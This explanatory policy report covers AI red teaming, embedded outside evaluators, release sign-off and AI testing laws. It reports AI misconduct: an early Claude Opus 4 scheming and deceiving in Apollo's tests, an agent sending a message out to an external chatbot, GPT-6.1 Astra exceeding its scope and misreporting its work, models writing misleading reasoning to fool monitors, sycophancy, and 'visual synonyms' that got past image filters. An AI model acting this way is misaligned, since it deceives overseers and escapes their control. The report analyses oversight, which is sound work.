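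Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. It says that evaluators need expertise in testing leading models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

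Accenture's work includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could train many new evaluators. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it assesses.

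### How the terms compare with outside standards

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among them. Some signatories work for organisations that hope to do this kind of evaluation, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in generous terms. The conditions are sensible all the same, and the new arrangements meet some of them much better than others:

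| Condition | How the arrangements compare |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control their reports, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire's and Accenture's commercial interests raise harder questions. |
| Companies use several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI has four, and Anthropic has at least three. |
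| Evaluators disclose their methods, access and findings, with short-lived redactions for a few critical interests, and can speak freely to the board | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits, and Transluce can reach OpenAI's board committee. But Transluce can't publish results about internal models, and Anthropic could remove anything non-public from METR's November report. |
| Companies don't retaliate, and funding continues after a critical report | Transluce's published terms mention neither protection from lawsuits nor guaranteed future funding. |
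| Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees and can speak to staff privately | Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like. Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not. |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also falls short of Apollo's own standard. In late September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted more limited access at OpenAI and called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, which seems fair. An assessor that insisted on full access might have got none, but accepting less makes it easier for a developer to claim that it has kept its promise.

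Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who she said help assessors find their blind spots. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the subjects they will study, but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House agreement and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

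OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because an assessor may have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. Transluce plans a follow-up with broader access, which will be an early test of whether OpenAI intends the pilot as a first step.

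### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reason to protect their intellectual property. An assessor might overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or learn how engineers solve a problem without copying a file. Vetting, supervision and cool-off periods reduce this risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that an assessor under strict rules could pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

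Security concerns call for caution in giving outside assessors access, but they also favour having assessors work in the developer's office. Remote testers may need login details that an intruder could steal from the testers' organisation. In the office, they can use company devices, and the developer can log what they do and check anything they take away. Slack access is harder to arrange because safety discussions appear alongside personal information and business plans. A developer could start by giving assessors access to the channels its staff use to handle incidents and safety tests.

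Legal exposure may worry companies more, now that California has sued OpenAI over the break-in. A court can demand an assessor's records. A federal court earlier ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments stay voluntary, only companies that allow them take on this risk. That is unfair to the more open companies, which is one argument for requiring outside audits by law.

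Hosting assessors also takes staff time, for example to vet them, set up their accounts and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of this work resembles taking on a new employee. Six extra people should be manageable for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, but sending six specialists to one client is a much heavier burden for an evaluation organisation.

### Money, repeat business and too few evaluators

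OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors cash, free use of its models or both, and that this compensation never depended on the results. Some assessors declined it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Without such help, few non-profits could afford an analysis like the one that cost $400,000 that summer.

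Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs the developer to invite it back. METR, for example, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year and now has staff in Anthropic's offices. This experience probably improves METR's work, but it also gives METR more to lose if the relationship ends. There is no evidence that this has softened its reports, and METR was willing to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

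Commercial ties can create a more direct conflict. Mowshowitz says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as equivalent to an independent report. Apollo, which will assess whether OpenAI could detect subversion, also offers its own monitoring product. It should explain in its reports how it keeps the two separate.

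Developers could pay into a common fund several years in advance, with an independent body choosing who assesses each company. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing its income. The developer would still control access, so the agreement would also have to require it to publish its reasons if it ended an assessment early.

The shortage of qualified evaluators would remain. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded work may draw staff away from research and from testing models before release. METR already has six people at Anthropic and two planned assessments at OpenAI. Scarcity gives the best evaluators some bargaining power, since a developer can't easily find others as credible. But it also leaves a few organisations, with similar training and perhaps similar blind spots, to assess most of the industry. Longer cool-off periods would protect trade secrets but could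 make the shortage worse, because specialists may not want jobs that restrict where they can work next.

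## How do findings affect the decision to release?

The developer decides what to do about a flaw in its model, no matter who finds it. A report from an employee, a contractor or an outside tester passes through several people before it reaches an executive, and any of them can lose it, soften it or close it too soon.

### One finding, from report to sign-off

Suppose that on the sixth day of testing the email assistant, a tester poses as a stranger and emails a test mailbox. In 3 of 20 attempts, the assistant copies a paragraph from an unrelated private message into its draft reply.

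| Step | What should happen | How the finding can be lost or downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The tester files the full exchange, the mailbox contents and the count of 3 in 20 | The tester takes it for a fluke and files nothing |
| Reproduction | A colleague gets the same result on the same version | The colleague tries a few times, sees no leak and closes the report |
| Severity rating | The team rates the flaw as serious, because any stranger could exploit it | The product manager argues that customers will check every draft |
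| Repair | Engineers stop the assistant from using one person's messages in a reply to another unless the customer asks | Engineers block only the wording the tester used |
| Retest | Someone who didn't write the repair tries new variations on the version that customers will get | The engineer resends the original email, sees no leak and marks the problem as solved |
| Repeatable test | The company adds many similar emails to the tests it runs on every new version | Nobody maintains the tests, or the company trains the model on them |
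| Residual risk | The team states how often a leak could still happen and what would limit the harm | "No leaks in 300 attempts" becomes "fixed" in the summary |
| Review | People who don't work on the product read the evidence and recommend release, delay or conditions | They get a summary the night before the launch |
| Sign-off | An executive decides and records the reasons | The executive approves the launch on condition of extra monitoring, which nobody sets up |

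An intermittent leak like this one is easy to miss when someone tries to reproduce it. If the true rate is 15%, ten new attempts have about a 20% chance of showing no leak, which would lead a colleague to conclude wrongly that the problem had gone away. Thirty attempts would cut that chance to under 1%. The person checking a report should therefore choose the number of attempts based on the reported rate.

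The severity rating depends partly on whether customers read their drafts, a question the company left to a separate user study. The company should keep the rating high until the study's results arrive. The product manager may prefer a lower rating because it would let the launch go ahead before then.

OpenAI turned some of its red-teaming findings on DALL-E 3 into repeatable tests. Open-ended red teaming had uncovered gaps in how the image generator handled misleading pictures, sexual content and self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues describe how staff took the testers' requests in some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused the forbidden ones or rewritten them enough. Such tests are easy to rerun, but OpenAI built them only for selected areas, so a problem without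 a test could return unnoticed in a later version.

The statement of residual risk should give both the test result and the failure rate it cannot rule out. For example, if 300 independent attempts produce no leaks, the assistant could still leak in up to 1% of similar emails. It also helps to record why the remaining risks are considered acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop being valid. For the email assistant, one such condition would be a new ability to open attachments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, says the company keeps this kind of record for its models.

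Staff can be slow to act on an urgent finding even after someone has seen it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got a message out to an external chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞.

### Who signs off

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews one report on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and another on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group then judges the residual risk and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, the company's leadership can approve or reject this advice, so the group can't stop a release on its own. The board's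 Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must sufficiently minimise that risk before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the company had met them, at a time when they were losing customers to the rival.

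Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On September 1, the company was still using the existing Critical threshold to classify its Astra model.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. Until February 2026, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about a model that might have reached a threshold. If they decided to release it, they first told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic says that since April the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

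These risk reports are broader than a threshold test, because in them Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Anthropic also sets out what the whole industry should do at each level of capability, but says it can't commit to following all of those recommendations alone. It has promised to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

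Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before publicly launching any model that reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", to check that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The previous version, from February 2025, left approval of the company's response to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, and said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It is less clear which executive at Google makes the final decision, or what role the board of its parent company, Alphabet, plays.

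None of these arrangements appears to give anyone outside the company a veto over a release. They are useful mainly because they make particular people read the evidence and put their names to a decision.

### OpenAI's three stages

A single decision just before launch comes too late to prevent any harm the model causes inside the company before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

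During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Internal deployment is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and whether monitors could detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model would act in the same situations. OpenAI also applies the filters against hacking and biological weapons that it uses on public versions.

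Before public release, OpenAI runs a wider set of safety tests and attacks the model again with its automated red-teaming system. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour. This review is valuable because it brings evidence from real work into the release decision.

OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short. It is less clear about who checks these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group may review them at each stage, which suggests that it doesn't review all of them, and the board committee has general oversight. The advisory group's review should probably be mandatory before a model is used internally, since models that nobody intended to release caused the break-in at Hugging Face.

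### When the company repaired the model

The simplest success came with DALL-E 2. Before its 2022 launch, outside testers found a category of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images. Ahmad and colleagues call these requests "visual synonyms", harmless descriptions that produce images resembling forbidden ones. Because the testers had reported a category instead of a single request, OpenAI knew which kind of weakness to address, and it strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

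This was easy because the flaw broke a clear rule, a person could confirm it by looking at a picture, and OpenAI could repair it without giving up the product. The published account gives no figure for how often the same kind of request worked after the repair, so it is evidence that the finding reached the right people, but not that the problem disappeared.

### When good numbers outweighed testers' unease

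On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May.

Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and so did small trials in which some users got the new version and others the old one. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's subjective impressions. They released it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

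The testers hadn't reported sycophancy as such. Some had been more concerned about a change in tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. Their impression would have been hard to act on at almost every step that the email assistant's leak went through, because nobody could reproduce "slightly off" on demand or give it a severity rating. The user trials produced clear figures, but these measured the wrong thing, since people may well like a model that flatters them.

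OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. This is the right lesson, but managers could follow it more easily if testers had a way to turn an impression into something others could check. If a tester says a model feels wrong, the launch could wait two days while they collect examples and form a hypothesis. The delay would have done OpenAI little harm in April 2025 because the previous version was still working.

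### When outside testers advised against release

Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either internally or externally, after finding that the model often schemed and deceived when deception would help it reach a goal. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later versions of itself. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025 and released a later version of Opus 4 the same month.

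Anthropic didn't necessarily ignore the advice when it released the model. According to Anthropic, the early version followed harmful instructions from whoever set it up far too readily, partly because staff had accidentally left out some training data. In many of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal above all else. Apollo thought the attempts at sabotage would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic said further training had substantially reduced the problem.

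The retest is the weakest part of this account. Anthropic based its confidence on similar cases it had explored with later versions, rather than on a repeat of Apollo's tests on the final model. The people who made the fix therefore also judged whether it worked. When an outside tester recommends against release, the developer should let the same tester test the fixed version, or state publicly why it didn't. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing such harsh advice, which let readers question its response.

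### When the company withheld a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users.

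This is good evidence that findings can stop a launch at a large developer even when stopping it is expensive. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The flaws also mattered most for the model's intended work, since customers would have given it long tasks with little supervision. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did weakens that supervision further.

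Outsiders can't tell how strict the bar was, however, because the reports don't identify the two evaluations or give their scores. Comparing a model with its predecessor can also let standards slip if the company accepts a small decline with each version. A fixed minimum would prevent this. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI reported that the predecessor in this case, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

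OpenAI planned to keep building on the same base model while it worked on the failings. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes. The September decision was therefore closer to a failed retest than a permanent rejection. Its value depends on whether OpenAI fixed the underlying failings in the later version or only trained it until it passed two particular evaluations.

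In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided in November to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This condition makes sense for a very capable model, since filters may be all that stops a criminal from using its most dangerous abilities. A pause in general release still allows a developer to supply the model to vetted organisations.

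The pause will be easier to evaluate if Anthropic says how good the filters have to be. In its July policy, Anthropic set a goal that could help: for its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks in its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. If the team met that goal and then found little in the new filters, its result would be much more convincing than an internal judgement that the filters had improved.

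### Thresholds or judgement?

A company that sets a threshold in advance decides what it won't accept before it has a finished model and a launch date. Outsiders can then check whether it kept its word. Managers who decide case by case can respond to a problem nobody predicted, but they can also find reasons to approve almost anything, particularly under a deadline like the one OpenAI faced before it launched GPT-4o in 2024.

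Finding that a model has crossed a threshold rarely settles whether to release it. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding meant that stronger safeguards were required, and OpenAI released the model that month. Someone still had to judge whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical standard for that.

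It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy didn't require one.

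The current version of that threshold is no easier to measure. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if using AI to do AI research doubles the pace of progress. In the company's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain would bring an 81-fold gain. To apply the second criterion, Anthropic would need to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which it cannot determine by testing a model.

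OpenAI deals with such doubts partly by being cautious. It says it treats what a model achieves in a one-time test as the least the model can do, because better tools and techniques may get more out of it later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible for dangerous abilities, because missing a danger could lead to a disaster, which is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

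Another weakness of thresholds is that the company that sets them can change them. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it launched Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic called the change minor, and protecting a model from a determined employee with the right access is very hard. But a change so close to a launch looks like the company adjusting its requirements to fit the product, whatever the reason.

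Anthropic made a larger change in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under its original policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that such a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

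The argument is plausible, but every developer can make it by pointing to a rival that seems less careful. It also leaves people who trusted the earlier promise in a difficult position. A commenter on the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees said the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Anthropic's decision to pause releases in November shows that it can still act without such a commitment, but a voluntary pause is easier to end than one the company has committed to.

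The cases suggest using thresholds and judgement for different purposes. A failed threshold should block a release, and nobody should be able to waive it during that launch. Passing should only make the model eligible for release, so that reviewers can still hold it back for a reason no test covered, as OpenAI should have done in April 2025. If executives want to release a model despite a reviewer's objection, they should explain why in writing to the board committee. These rules would cause some unnecessary delays and encourage companies to set low thresholds, which is one reason for people outside the company to help set them.

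### Should a company decide alone?

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding whether to release the model. Having the best model on the market brings clear financial rewards, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI announced its decision. Jackson argues that even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, rivals that are behind have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

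Jackson doubts that OpenAI withheld the model to make it sound powerful, as cynics might suggest, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A reader of the article objected that only the company that made the model can decide not to release it. That is true of a voluntary decision, but someone else could be given the power to block a release.

Some of the developers' own writing supports Jackson. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, concluded that red teaming needs to be combined with thresholds that outsiders specify and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. Its reason is that one developer's idea of a sound risk assessment may be very different from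 another's.

An outside authority that approved releases would need scarce specialists to understand the evidence, and it might approve a model mainly because the developer's report was long and technical. It could also delay fixes that would make users safer. A practical arrangement would leave most decisions with the company and require outside approval only for models that cross the highest thresholds.

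In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

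The sources were anonymous and weren't a representative sample, so the article can't show how many employees hold these views. They said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy monitors. If that is right, a model could pass a review because the reviewers were reading a false explanation, and neither a threshold nor an experienced committee would do much to prevent this.

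OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply resolves the fear about executives' motives, because the public would have to trust those same executives to believe it. The decisions to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause Anthropic's releases are better evidence of motive, because both companies gave something up to make them.

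Some people at the companies have proposed keeping the strongest models internal and selling only products that use them, but Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers, but OpenAI's staff could still have used the model. A finding serious enough to stop a launch should therefore also lead the developer to reconsider who inside the company may use the model, with what access and under whose supervision.

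## Which laws and public commitments require this testing?

Of the main European and American laws on the most capable AI models, only the European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to attack their own models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so each developer decides how much red teaming its framework includes. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies, covers safety teams, auditors and internal controls.

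| Instrument | Who must comply | Main requirements on testing | What the developer decides | Enforcement and start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate models, including documented adversarial testing | Methods, amount of testing and choice of testers | European Commission; duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
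| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Qualified teams with enough time, access and resources, and usually outside evaluators | Much of what counts as "adequate" | European Commission, through the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments | Which tests to run, and when to use outsiders | State Attorney General; since January 2026 |
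| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same as California | The same | State Attorney General; from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same companies | The same, plus an annual independent audit | The same, and which auditor to hire | State Attorney General; from January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Safety team, outside auditor and minimum standards for controls | Nearly everything | No legal enforcement; deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |

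### The European duty

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that arise from those models' abilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states' laws.

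The duty can also cover models that customers never use. The Act exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's official Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks are enough or who should carry them out. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which CSET calls a strong incentive. Under Article 55, a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

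### What Appendix 3 of the Code requires

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter sets standards for testing. Evaluation teams must have technical skill, knowledge of the particular risk, and enough computing power, staff and engineering support. The Code gives 20 working days, including time to design the tests and analyse the results, as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. OpenAI's single week of tests on GPT-4o in 2024 would fall well short of this, although the several weeks of dry runs beforehand might count towards it.

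The Code also requires signatories to use the best available methods to bring out a model's abilities, and to match those methods to the resources of likely attackers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains. Testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent external evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

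Both exceptions could become large loopholes. The developer has to judge whether a new model is comparably safe, and it may need outside testers to discover that it isn't. Unsuccessful searches could also be common because evaluators are scarce. The Commission can check how companies use these exceptions because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must submit a report on each model, including any external evaluations, before releasing it.

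The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits its safety chapter to providers of models and excludes providers of systems built on them. A company that built the email assistant on someone else's model would therefore usually have no duty under Article 55 to red-team the assistant. The model's developer would have to test for systemic risks but might never examine the approval screen.

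### California and New York

The state laws apply to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. The laws focus on catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve specific dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping human control. An email assistant that leaks private messages wouldn't normally count as a catastrophic risk.

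The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits.

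New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, reviews test results before release or extensive internal use, and uses third parties to assess risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller developer with a model above the computing threshold has to publish only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

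Every three months, large developers must normally send an office in New York's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries can alert officials to dangers before a model is released, but a company that does little assessment will have little to report.

These laws make a company's promises legally enforceable, but the promises may be vague. In its policy, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic promises evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". In its framework, OpenAI promises independent evaluations "when available and feasible". A state could penalise a company for breaking such a promise, but would have trouble proving that an outside test had been appropriate or feasible.

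The New York and Illinois laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The exception is sensible because companies might otherwise avoid looking for deception. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test of hacking ability. Any deception there would count only if it was aimed at the developer's controls and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

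### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes Illinois's audit requirement as part of a broader shift away from relying on companies' own reports.

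The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms for the audit:

- Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results.
- The auditor must have experience of working with people who understand the safety of these models.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.
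- The auditor reports any significant departures from the law's requirements, assesses the company's internal controls, and describes the methods and evidence used.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

These terms would make it hard for a company to claim it had run tests that it hadn't. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, including whether the company follows its own framework, and doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. If a company promises 10,000 automated attacks in its framework and runs them, the auditor can confirm that it kept its promise even if 10,000 is far too few for the danger in question. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may not see all the evidence behind the auditor's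 conclusions.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be a far smaller share. An American developer may therefore worry more about the publicity from a state lawsuit than about the penalty. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

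### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

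By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments don't mention red teaming, and a company could meet the December deadlines without running any new tests. OpenAI has already presented its voluntary embedded assessments as fulfilling a White House agreement, so companies seem to have considerable freedom to decide what counts as meeting a commitment.

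The White House pledges of July 2023 covered internal and external red teaming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023), but they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Fortune, 2023). The 2026 accord provides for auditors, but so far it includes no published testing standard for them.

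The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In Congress, the main proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

The federal government also tests models itself. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements letting it test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order on government review of models before release followed in June.

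### Box-ticking or competition?

Critics of mandatory testing worry that companies will do the minimum and produce the right paperwork. METR (2025) has published a free template for a framework that follows the Code, with ready-made headings for qualified teams, adequate resources and external assessors. The template is useful to a company that wants to comply, but a careless one could fill in the headings without changing how it tests. In banking, a formal review at JPMorgan didn't prevent the London Whale losses. Detailed rules could also tie testers to methods that soon go out of date.

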